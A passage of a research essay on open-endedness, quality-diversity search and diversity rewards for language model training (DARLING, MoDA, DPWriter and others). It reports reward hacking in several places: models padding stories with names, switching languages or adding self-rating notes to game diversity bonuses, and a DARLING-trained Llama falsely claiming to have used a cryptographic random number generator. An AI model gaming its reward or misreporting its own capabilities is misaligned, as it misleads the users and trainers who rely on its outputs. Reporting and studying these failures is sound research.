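Reinforcement learning researchers approached the same difficulty with a method they call curiosity. A curious agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next and is rewarded for the prediction error, so it heads for places it can't yet predict well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments with no other reward. One version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels.

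But if what happens next is truly random, even a perfect model keeps making prediction errors, so the reward never runs out. The standard thought experiment is a television that changes channel at random, which a curious agent could watch forever. Burda and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the reward after enough time.

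Novelty search measures distance from past behaviour instead of prediction error, so it isn't quite the same mechanism. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) still apply the objection to it in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, and the objection makes sense for text because each random string of words is far from the one before.

One remedy is to reward learning instead of surprise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this first solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, which counted something as interesting only if the prediction error fell over time. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a recent version:

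reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If the model's error on television static is 1.0 both before and after an update, the reward is zero. If its error on how a door opens falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the reward is ln 5, or about 1.6. Once the model has mastered the door, that reward disappears too, and the agent has a reason to move on. A second network estimates the earlier error, because Hou and colleagues prove that comparing two individual models can give a negative reward even when learning has taken place. Their agents explored more of a noisy maze than agents using earlier methods, but Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

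Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turn the same idea into a definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of things and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

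- Novelty: whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later item that is harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has a higher expected ℓ(t, T′) than ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any given later item easier to predict. If t < t′ < T, the expected ℓ(t′, T) is lower than ℓ(t, T).

A television showing uniform static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the static and later pictures are then no less predictable on average than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A poet could pass both tests if each new collection surprised readers, but surprised those who knew the earlier collections less than it surprised newcomers.

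This deals with noise, but it doesn't determine what is worth reading. Hughes and colleagues leave the choice of observer open, and give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The observer also chooses which features to predict, and in this definition "interesting" refers only to that choice. A system that kept inventing rhyme schemes might count as open-ended to an observer who tracked only those, even if every poem was about the sea.

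### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search restores the quality score but uses it to compare only similar candidates. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the best-known version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, a draft whose experiments they call preliminary. The user picks a measure of quality and a few dimensions along which candidates should vary, then divides each dimension into intervals or categories to form a grid. Each cell holds at most one candidate. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of its candidate, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. If that cell is empty, the copy takes it. Otherwise, the cell keeps whichever of the two candidates has the higher quality score.

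Here is a small archive of poems, with invented scores out of 10:

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Dark | 6 | 8 | Empty |

Suppose the algorithm picks the happy limerick and asks a language model for a variation, and the model returns a dark limerick scoring 4. This is the lowest score in the collection, but the algorithm keeps the poem because its cell was empty. Next comes a happy sonnet scoring 8. The algorithm discards it, although the judge scored it twice as high as the dark limerick, because the cell for happy sonnets already holds one scoring 9. Later a dark limerick scoring 5 arrives and replaces the one scoring 4.

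A search that kept the six best poems overall could easily end up with six happy sonnets. If the six poems in the filled grid were a GRPO group, training would also make the dark limerick less likely, because it scores 4 and the group's average is 7. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compares the cells to species. We want both fast ants and fast cheetahs, but racing them against each other would eliminate the ants.

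Protecting weak candidates can also improve the strong ones, because a weak candidate can be a stepping stone to a better one. The dark limerick might have a good last line that leads, after a few variations, to a better dark sonnet. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

The standard measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the best quality found in each cell. The poem archive's score starts at 38, rises to 42 when the first dark limerick is added, and reaches 43 when a better one replaces it. A method can therefore raise its QD score by filling more cells, even if the average quality falls.

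However, MAP-Elites only protects a poem from competition with poems in other cells. A strange dark limerick still has to compete with a conventional dark limerick, and if the judge is biased towards the familiar, the conventional one wins. MAP-Elites also doesn't change the model that writes the poems. The search therefore can't make the model more repetitive, as reinforcement learning can, but without the archive the model is no more inventive than before.

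Momennejad and Raileanu object instead that these methods reuse stepping stones whole. An archive can return a stored skill or behaviour, but the method doesn't break it into parts that could be used elsewhere. This seems less of a problem when a language model produces the variations, since it can take an image from one poem and a structure from another. They would reply that this recombination depends on what the language model has already learned, and that the search itself doesn't learn to recombine.

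### Language models as judges of quality and interest

MAP-Elites was first used on robots, whose height and speed a program can measure. The tone of a poem is harder to measure, but a language model can label it. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which language models do everything except keep the archive. One model writes a new text after seeing a few existing ones. Another answers yes or no when asked whether the text is good or on topic, and the probabilities of the two answers determine the quality score. The same method places the text on a scale, such as romance to horror.

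They tried it on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. By the language model's scores, QDAIF clearly beat every alternative. The researchers and selected colleagues then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed prompt with three examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
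| Keep only the 100 best texts as examples | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Keep every text as a possible example | 0.606 | 3.30 |

When people judged the texts, the archive's advantage over a fixed prompt nearly disappeared, and they rated the fixed prompt's texts higher on average. The researchers had helped the fixed prompt by choosing its three examples to cover a range of attitudes or story types. The archive compared better with the third row, selection on quality alone, which produced texts that people found both worse and less varied as a set.

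Bradley and colleagues also suspect reward hacking. Human ratings mostly agreed with the language model's, but agreement fell among texts the model scored between 0.995 and 1, where a long search for high scores will end up.

In a test on poetry, GPT-4 wrote the poems, scored them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into 25 cells, one for each combination of five forms and five tones. After 200 rounds, the QD score was 130 out of a possible 250. Writing 200 poems independently gave 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time gave 99. The search still missed some cells, including limericks, so the researchers tried naming a randomly chosen form and tone in each request. This version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for poems of randomly chosen forms and tones with no earlier poem to rewrite, though with an older version of GPT-4 the search did better. Much of the gain in variety may therefore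 come from listing the kinds of poem one wants, which requires no search.

Language models can also judge whether something is interesting. An agent that has learned to collect one log can learn to collect two, then three, and each of these tasks is new and learnable but pointless. To avoid such tasks, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) told a language model which tasks an agent could already do and asked which others would be interesting to learn next. In simulated worlds, agents that trained on tasks that the model picked and that they were making progress on learned more than agents that chose tasks by progress alone. The language model fills the role that Hughes and colleagues give to the observer. It was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting, but that doesn't mean it can recognise something interesting that nobody has written about.

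The most recent example, *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, October 2026), applies quality-diversity search to recommendations, where the reasons for choosing an item are open-ended even though the list of items is fixed. One task was to suggest companies that Disney might buy, from a list of 6,332. A selection rule picks a company, favouring ones that look promising or are unlike those already in the archive. A language model reads three earlier recommendations and writes a reason to buy the company. A different language model then compares this recommendation with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If the recommendation is new, it is added to the archive. Otherwise it has to beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison.

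Ishida and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones that used the same archive. These are average quality scores, with the number of recommendations in the final archive in brackets:

| Task and judge | Archive only | With earlier examples | Full QD-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, language model (0–10) | 2.40 (85) | 2.51 (135) | 2.91 (214) |
| JPMorgan, language model (0–10) | 2.88 (95) | 2.54 (108) | 3.04 (183) |
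| Picture books, a reader's own ratings (1–5) | 4.19 (297) | 4.17 (318) | 4.12 (336) |

QD-Rec had the highest average quality in most of the tasks that a language model judged, and it usually built the largest archive. On the task with human ratings, it built a larger archive but didn't improve quality. Even those ratings don't measure whether people like the explanations for the recommendations, because readers had rated only the books.

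The scores for Disney and JPMorgan are also low in absolute terms, partly because a recommendation that counts as new can enter the archive without being good. A developer could get a shorter, better list by requiring a minimum score, but a strict minimum would remove the weak early ideas the archive is meant to protect, along with useless ones.

### Who chooses the dimensions

In MAP-Elites, the user decides in advance which differences count. Bradley and colleagues point out that a search across genres won't explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone adds narration as a dimension. They also found that a dimension can distort the stories. When they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters.

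Adding every dimension a writer might care about is impractical. With five categories each, two dimensions make 25 cells, five make 3,125 and ten make nearly 10 million. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, avoid the grid by making similar candidates repel each other. Their objective adds up the quality of all the candidates, then subtracts an amount for each pair:

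Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ · fⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / γ²)

Here f is quality, d is the distance between two candidates' descriptions and γ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Two identical poems that each score 9 have a combined value of 9 + 9 − 9 = 9, so the duplicate adds nothing. If the poems are very different, their combined value is nearly 18. The method requires scores that change smoothly as a candidate changes. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested it on a mathematical function and on images, so it would need adapting for text. Someone still has to choose what the descriptions measure.

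Dharna and colleagues assess novelty without choosing dimensions in advance. Their system writes programs that play against each other, in a game of tag between cars and in a contest to extract a password from a chatbot. For each new program, an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, finds the nearest neighbours in the archive, and a language model judges whether the new program is truly different from them. QD-Rec's entry rule follows this design. This method can detect kinds of difference that nobody listed beforehand, which a grid can't do. In the game of tag, the resulting strategies were better than strong human-designed ones, but so were those from a simpler version that kept only one strategy per side and optimised only for performance.

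It is harder to see what such a system leaves out. A grid's row and column headings show what it excludes, but if a language model treats two stories as the same because it fails to detect a shift in irony, the archive drops one of them and no one finds out. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, left such decisions to people.

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest how much the description matters. When they divided the hard maze into a grid of four squares and recorded only the square where each robot stopped, novelty search still solved it consistently. When they recorded only the distance from the goal, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. The grid was crude but still separated distant parts of the maze, whereas the distance measure grouped together robots that had stopped on opposite sides of the goal. Describing stories only by their quality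 scores would create the same problem, because two stories can be mediocre in entirely different ways and only one of them may lead to a better one.

### Where a program can check the answer

The judge is much less of a problem when a program can test what the search finds. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. High-scoring programs go into a database of several separate populations, and a few of them are included in the model's prompt for the next program. In one experiment, the programs had to build large cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. FunSearch found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

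AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) works on larger programs and organises its database partly like MAP-Elites. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. Successors such as ShinkaEvolve are designed to get comparable results from fewer attempts.

These systems keep a database of different programs only because one of them may lead to a better score, so nobody has to decide whether a program is interesting. The search can also try very strange programs, because an evaluator that counts the points in a cap set won't score nonsense as a discovery. Novelty search in an unbounded space risks rewarding nonsense because it is new, and poetry has no equivalent count to prevent that.

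AI has since solved far more famous problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. These results should not be credited to novelty search, archives or any particular reward. Alpöge says he guided the model's approach himself until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

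## The view that variety can be written into the reward

An archive keeps the results of a search varied but doesn't change the model that writes them. Other researchers want the model itself to produce more varied outputs, so they reward each output partly for differing from others written for the same prompt. GRPO makes this easy because the policy already writes a group of outputs for every prompt. If the outputs are jokes, for example, the program compares each joke with the rest of its group and raises the reward of the unusual ones, so the same joke can receive a high reward in one group and a low reward in another.

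With such a reward, a joke earns less as it becomes more common, which pushes back against collapse.

### How DARLING works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who proposed DMPO.) A classifier, trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent, sorts the G outputs for a prompt into clusters. Each output then earns

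reward = quality × (G − n) / (G − 1)

where n is the size of its own cluster. The fraction is the share of the other outputs that differ from this one. Suppose the policy writes eight coffee jokes in three clusters, with invented quality scores:

| Joke | Copies | Quality | Share of others that differ | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
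| Coffee gets mugged | 5 | 0.9 | 3/7 | 0.39 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Depresso | 2 | 0.8 | 6/7 | 0.69 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Cold brew's gap year | 1 | 0.6 | 7/7 | 0.60 | −0.24 | +0.11 |

DARLING drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Every advantage here has the opposite sign from the one it would have if training rewarded quality alone. Quality-only training would make the mugged joke even more common, but DARLING makes it rarer and gives the largest advantage to depresso, which is both fairly good and fairly rare.

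This process stops before all jokes are equally likely. A joke of quality q that the policy produces with probability p receives an average reward of q × (1 − p). If the classifier makes no mistakes and there is no KL penalty, the probabilities settle where every joke the policy still produces has the same average reward. For these three jokes, the probabilities are about 45%, 38% and 17%.

DARLING also handles bad outputs better than IPS-GRPO does. With ten kinds of joke scoring 0.9 and a thousand scoring 0.1, IPS-GRPO's ideal policy gave the good kinds only 8% of the probability. Under DARLING, ten good kinds with a tenth of the probability each would earn 0.81, and a bad joke can't earn more than 0.1, so the bad kinds would die out. But an eleventh kind scoring 0.8 would die out too, because the pressure for variety weakens as variety grows.

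The variety signal also vanishes at both extremes. If all eight outputs are equivalent, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. If the classifier labels all eight as different, as it might with long stories, the fraction is 1 for each and only quality affects the reward.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Language models judged the writing, and a benchmark called NoveltyBench counted how many distinct answers each model gave to a prompt:

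| Model | Creative writing win rate | Creative writing rating (Elo) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| With DARLING | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half. DARLING prevented that loss but added little variety beyond what the model started with. DARLING made the larger model more varied than it was before training. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

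The variety scores probably overstate how varied the method's answers are, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the classifier that NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. On pairs it wasn't trained on, DARLING's classifier agreed with people 78% of the time.

Much of the variety also depended on removing the division by the standard deviation. With the division left in, the smaller model gave 3.35 distinct answers under the same reward, fewer than before training.

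### Why multiply?

Whether the program adds or multiplies the quality and variety scores affects how it ranks bad but unusual outputs. Suppose seven of eight outputs are the mugged joke, with quality 0.9, and the eighth is gibberish, with quality 0.1. If an output's variety score is the share of the other outputs that differ from it, each copy of the joke scores 1/7 and the gibberish scores 1. Adding the two scores ranks the gibberish higher, at 1.1 to the joke's 1.04. Multiplying them ranks the joke higher, at 0.13 to the gibberish's 0.1.

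Even under multiplication, though, the joke wins only narrowly, and gibberish with a quality score of 0.2 would beat it. Multiplying can also penalize novelty if the reward model gives negative scores, because a bad output then scores lower the more unusual it is.

Li and colleagues found little difference between multiplying the two scores and adding them after putting them on the same scale. Adding gave 5.23 distinct answers and a creative writing win rate of 69.2%, compared with 5.49 and 68.8% for multiplying. They preferred multiplication mainly because it needs no weight to balance the scores.

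Most later designs instead give no credit for variety until an output passes a quality threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested a reward without that threshold. A small weight on variety made the model only modestly more varied. Weights ten and a hundred times larger made it much more varied, but its accuracy on general tests fell when it answered in its varied mode.

### Other ways to reward a difference

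**Distance between embeddings.** A classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, but an embedding model can measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. Albalak and colleagues built a version called Diversified GRPO as a baseline for their own method:

reward = σ((s − T)/τ) × average distance from the other outputs

Here s is the reward model's score, T is a threshold, τ sets how sharp the threshold is, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. An output scoring 2τ above the threshold gets 0.88 for quality and one scoring 4τ above it gets 0.98. Differences between good and excellent outputs therefore matter little, and distance largely decides among them. The idea comes from Chung and colleagues, who had added a similar preference for unusual texts to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Diversified GRPO needs no such pairs, because it scores what the policy writes during training.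 (Both it and DARLING produced fewer good, new and distinct answers than Albalak and colleagues' own method, which rewards the creative process.)

The average distance between outputs can overstate their variety. If six outputs consist of three copies of one joke and three of another, and the two jokes are at a distance of 1, each output's average distance from the other five is 0.6, even though the model has produced only two jokes.

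**Separate modes.** *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by measuring each output's distance from its nearest neighbour, which is zero for all six of those jokes. Its method, MoDA, also lets the model vary its outputs only when a user wants variety. During training, MoDA puts a role prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", before the same request, and each role has to produce something unlike the other five. The prompts don't give the roles personalities. Without a role number, the model gives ordinary single answers.

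MoDA sets a threshold for each prompt by scoring five answers from the untrained model and choosing a value somewhat above the lowest score. An output that clears the threshold earns credit for distance on top of its quality reward.

Training raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers to open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.48. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its accuracy on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%, but the researchers ran those tests without role numbers, so the gain doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. Quality scores for those answers rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 on a test of scientific hypotheses. In a version that reasons before answering, variety rose even more, but the NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.90 to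 3.39.

*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces variety at the planning stage, before the model writes the text. The model first writes a plan in five parts, covering the goal and audience, the information and point of view, the structure, the style, and the reader's experience. For each part it drafts many continuations, and the program keeps a set that share few word sequences. For a story about three friends at four in the morning, one of the plans was for an allegory based on the three little pigs. The model then turns the remaining plans into finished texts. Texts above a quality threshold receive a bonus for word sequences that no other text in the group contains.

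Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B and tested them on three writing benchmarks. With Qwen on WritingBench, DPWriter's texts were 15% further apart in meaning than GRPO's and scored slightly higher on quality (6.43 against 6.32). The bonus mattered more than the branching. Removing the bonus lowered the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 8.66 to 7.99, while removing the branching lowered it only to 8.59.

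DARLING performed less well in their experiments than in Li and colleagues'. On Qwen it produced 7.07 distinct answers, fewer than plain GRPO's 7.77, and on Llama it produced 5.79, slightly more than GRPO's 5.69. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, but the result suggests that DARLING's gains depend on the model and the training set-up.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward differences that a reader might notice. A language model labels each of ten stories by genre (nine categories), tone (humorous, sombre or neutral) and style (descriptive, action or dialogue), and the reward is highest when the labels are spread evenly. A fourth term rewards stories for using names that the others don't. Stories earn these rewards only if they pass at least two of three checks: they follow the prompt, have a proper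 ending and contain no remarks to the user.

Before this training, the researchers exposed the models to 150 books of fiction, then partly restored their ability to follow instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with all scores from 0 to 1:

| Version | Quality | Share of genres, tones and styles used | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.922 | 0.452 | 0.125 |
| Diversity reward only | 0.994 | 0.478 | 0.167 |
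| Fiction only | 0.742 | 0.557 | 0.174 |
| Fiction, then diversity reward | 0.990 | 0.672 | 0.226 |

Human stories for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297. The reward alone barely widened the range of genres, tones and styles. This makes sense, because GRPO can reinforce a sombre western only if the policy sometimes writes one. The books seem to have supplied the variety, which the reward then selected and strengthened. Quality rose mostly because stories no longer stopped before the end. With Gemma 2 9B, distance rose less, from 0.124 to 0.179.

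Three people then rated sets of five stories on a scale of 1 to 5. The full method scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for variety. DQO, another method that rewards distance between embeddings, scored 4.01 and 2.82, and Chung and colleagues' preference method scored 1.79 and 2.95. These ratings are better evidence than automatic scores alone, although the raters didn't see stories from the original model.

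### How models exploit the bonus

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried several formulas for names, and their results show how easily a sensible reward goes wrong. The first formula gives each name an overlap, the share of the other stories that contain it, then scores the story as

(1 − average overlap)^h

Suppose a story has two names, Elias, which appears in all nine other stories, and Marguerite, which appears in none. The average overlap is 0.5, so with h = 5, the value they chose for their final model, the score is 0.03. The model could raise the score by renaming Elias. But it could also keep him and mention eight new people, which lowers the average overlap to 0.1 and raises the score to 0.59.

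Training found the second solution:

| Formula | Different names in ten stories | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28 | 4.7 |
| Average overlap | 62 | 2.8 |
| Average overlap, with a penalty for unusual numbers of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Total overlap | 21 | 2.1 |
| Average overlap, with a cap on the count | 26 | 1.5 |

The penalty helped only a little. It cuts the score to 37% when the number of names is one standard deviation from normal, but adding names can still raise the score. If two extra names put a story one standard deviation over, its score rises to 0.24 before the penalty and is still 0.09 after it, three times the score without the extra names. Using total overlap removes the benefit of adding names, but the model then used fewer names than before. The cap worked best. It ignores names beyond the number a story normally has, so adding many minor characters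 can't dilute the effect of Elias on the score.

An early version of the formula for tone had a less obvious flaw. Ten stories can't divide evenly among three tones, so the ideal split is 4/3/3, and this version rewarded a story according to how close its tone's count was to 3 or 4. With a split of 4/4/2, stories in the two common tones earned full marks and those in the rare tone earned 0.83, so training would have made the rare tone rarer. The final version reverses this incentive by deducting a third of a point from the common tones when two of them have four stories. With a split of 5/4/1, however, it still gives the single story in the rarest tone the lowest score, 0.67.

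Models can exploit other diversity bonuses too. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, a model trained on maths problems began switching languages and adding notes after its answers about which parts had been hard and how it would rate itself. Both habits raise the count without changing the solution. *Forty Shades of Blue* had to add a penalty for mixing languages, and one model still learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", apparently because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Removing these openings raised its quality score by about 20%.

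Cao and colleagues may have found another case in GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives higher rewards to outputs the policy was unlikely to produce. On one benchmark, a Llama model trained this way had the greatest distance in meaning of all the methods, but its win rate was 2.5%, compared with 21.7% for plain GRPO.

### The same idea with images

A reward that depends on the group seems to help image generators too. In DiverseGRPO, Liu and colleagues use a model of human visual similarity to sort the images for a caption into clusters. They then add a bonus to each image's quality score:

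reward = quality + weight × √(N/n)

Before weighting, each image's bonus is √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the caption and n is the size of the image's cluster. With eight images in clusters of five, two and one, the bonuses are 1.26, 2 and 2.83. The square root keeps a lone image's bonus from growing too large, but the bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a bad image can still get it.

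Liu and colleagues tested two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, with two reward models, and report 13% to 18% more semantic diversity at the same quality. The bonus accounts for only part of the gain, because they also changed how training restrains the model. These generators start from noise and remove it step by step, and the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the variety. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the model close to its original behaviour during those steps and relax the restraint later, when it is mostly refining details. DPWriter also tries to create variety early, in the plan for a piece of writing.

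### A bonus buys only the differences it measures

The most serious objection to all these designs is that training doesn't reward preserving differences that the bonus doesn't detect. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested this by replacing their reward for genre, tone, style and names with one for distance between embeddings. The stories moved further apart in meaning, from 0.174 after the fiction training to 0.230. But their variety scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36 for tone and from 0.55 to 0.24 for style, losses that the distance alone would not have shown.

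*Forty Shades of Blue* gives another example. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles kept that book and added *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The embeddings presumably placed these six books well apart, but the model seems to have kept choosing titles that contain "night".

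Rewarding one specific kind of variety may not increase other kinds. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes DisCo, a method that penalises an image generator for giving the people in a picture similar faces. This solves a real problem, but it needn't make the compositions more varied. Likewise, ten stories can vary in genre, tone and character names but still share one plot.

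Supporters can answer that rewarding some kinds of variety also increases others. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did not reward distance between embeddings in their main method, yet it rose from 0.125 to 0.226, almost as high as when they rewarded it directly. A broad set of rewards may therefore produce some differences that nobody listed. But when they rewarded embedding distance directly, variety of tone and style fell, so developers can't rely on this effect.

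### Can variety improve quality?

Li and colleagues also argue that rewarding variety improves individual answers, because the policy explores more during training. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) points out that when every output in a group has the same quality score, adding a variety score gives GRPO a learning signal again. On its own, this shows only that the model keeps learning something; if every answer is already correct, the added signal is entirely about variety.

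The best evidence comes from maths, where a program can check the answers. With Qwen3-4B, DARLING solved 26.9% of competition problems on the first try and 61.0% when given 128 tries, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% for GRPO. The bonus for unusual word sequences lowered first-try accuracy to 22.5%, which suggests that variety helps when the model tries a different method, but not when it writes the same method in odd words.

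For creative writing, the case is weaker than DARLING's headline results suggest. Its win rate with the smaller Llama model was 7.7 percentage points higher than GRPO's, but GRPO gained 7.0 points just from dropping the division by the standard deviation, with no reward for variety. The same change accounts for more than half of DARLING's gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. In maths, it made almost no difference, so it can't explain DARLING's gain there.

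The judges may also have liked things that a reader wouldn't. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the larger Llama model originally chose 53 four times. After training with DARLING, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it didn't have.

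## The view that the creative process should be rewarded, not the works

DARLING and the other methods that build variety into the reward still reinforce finished jokes and stories. Albalak and colleagues think training should instead reward the process that leads to creative work, so that a model learns how to find ideas without becoming more likely to repeat the ones it has already found. Two of these researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, invented novelty search. Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) profiles the team they now belong to at the company, which wants to automate scientific research.

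### The creative paradox

Albalak and colleagues call the problem with ordinary training the creative paradox. Their argument has four steps:

1. A creative work has to be new.
2. Reinforcing a work makes that work, and others like it, more likely.
3. A work that resembles earlier ones isn't new.
4. So a model that learns by reinforcing its creative works becomes less creative.

They take the third step very strictly, writing that novelty "is spent in the very act of its creation". The depresso joke can be new to a model only the first time the model tells it.

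The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to Edward Young and Immanuel Kant, who thought in the eighteenth century that learning meant imitating or following rules, and that neither could produce genius. Berys Gaut replies that imitation is more than copying. A child learns to talk by imitating other people, but she also absorbs the grammar and can then form her own sentences. Rules needn't prevent creativity either, because rules of thumb, unlike exact procedures, leave room for judgement.

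Albalak and colleagues would agree that there is something like a grammar of creativity to learn, but they worry that training doesn't automatically separate it from the examples. Gaut's child is an awkward case for them, though, because she learns grammar from finished sentences. A model might earn rewards for an odd joke about coffee, an odd story about a dog and an odd choice of reputable job. These works have little in common except their oddness, so training on them might teach the model to look for odd ideas, and not only to repeat these three.

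### When the reward penalises similarity

The second step is a problem only if a joke keeps its reward as it becomes common. DARLING lowers a joke's reward as it becomes common, so several jokes can coexist.

For their comparisons, Albalak and colleagues also trained a version of DARLING whose reward includes deviation, the average distance from eight answers that the model gave before training. Suppose the mugged joke has a deviation of 0.05, because the untrained model tells it constantly, while the depresso joke and the one about cold brew's gap year each have 0.3. With the earlier quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, quality times deviation is 0.045, 0.24 and 0.18. The mugged joke disappears, and the other two stabilize at 57% and 43% of the model's answers, where each has a reward of about 0.10.

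So reinforcement doesn't necessarily reduce a model to a single joke or make it "less creative". But this model has replaced one habitual answer with two new ones. Because the eight reference answers never change, depresso keeps its full deviation score long after it has become the model's usual joke. Adding recent answers to the reference set would remove that advantage, much as the archive does in novelty search.

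Albalak and colleagues suggest that future work measure novelty against a model's whole history. In their experiments, they froze the reference set for every method. Their results therefore measure how far each method moved from the same starting point and how varied its answers were afterwards, but they can't show that any method keeps finding new ideas.

### How creative priming works

Creative priming uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The priming model reads a request and writes a primer, a few sentences of advice on how to think about it. The response model reads both and writes the answer. Training changes only the priming model, so it does not directly make any particular answer more likely.

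For each training request, the priming model writes eight primers, and the response model writes eight answers to each one, 64 in all. Every primer then gets a score, and GRPO reinforces the primers that beat the average of the eight. The score is the product of six factors, each between 0 and 1:

| Factor | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Creativity of the answers | Deviation times quality for each answer, averaged over the eight |
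| Variety under one primer | Average distance between its eight answers |
| Variety between primers | Average distance from the answers to the other seven primers |
| Quality of the advice | A judge's rating of the primer |
| Variety of advice for one request | Average distance from the other seven primers |
| Variety of advice across requests | Average distance from primers for other requests |

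The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rates whether the advice suits the specific request, guides the thinking without dictating the content, addresses substance more than style, is consistent with what the user asked, and sticks to one idea.

Because the factors multiply, a primer that fails on one can't make up for it on the others. A primer that dictated a particular joke would make the eight answers nearly identical, so its score would be close to zero. If two primers differ only in that one's answers are 0.30 apart on average and the other's are 0.10 apart, the first scores three times as high. The last factor discourages advice such as "be original", which could go in front of any request.

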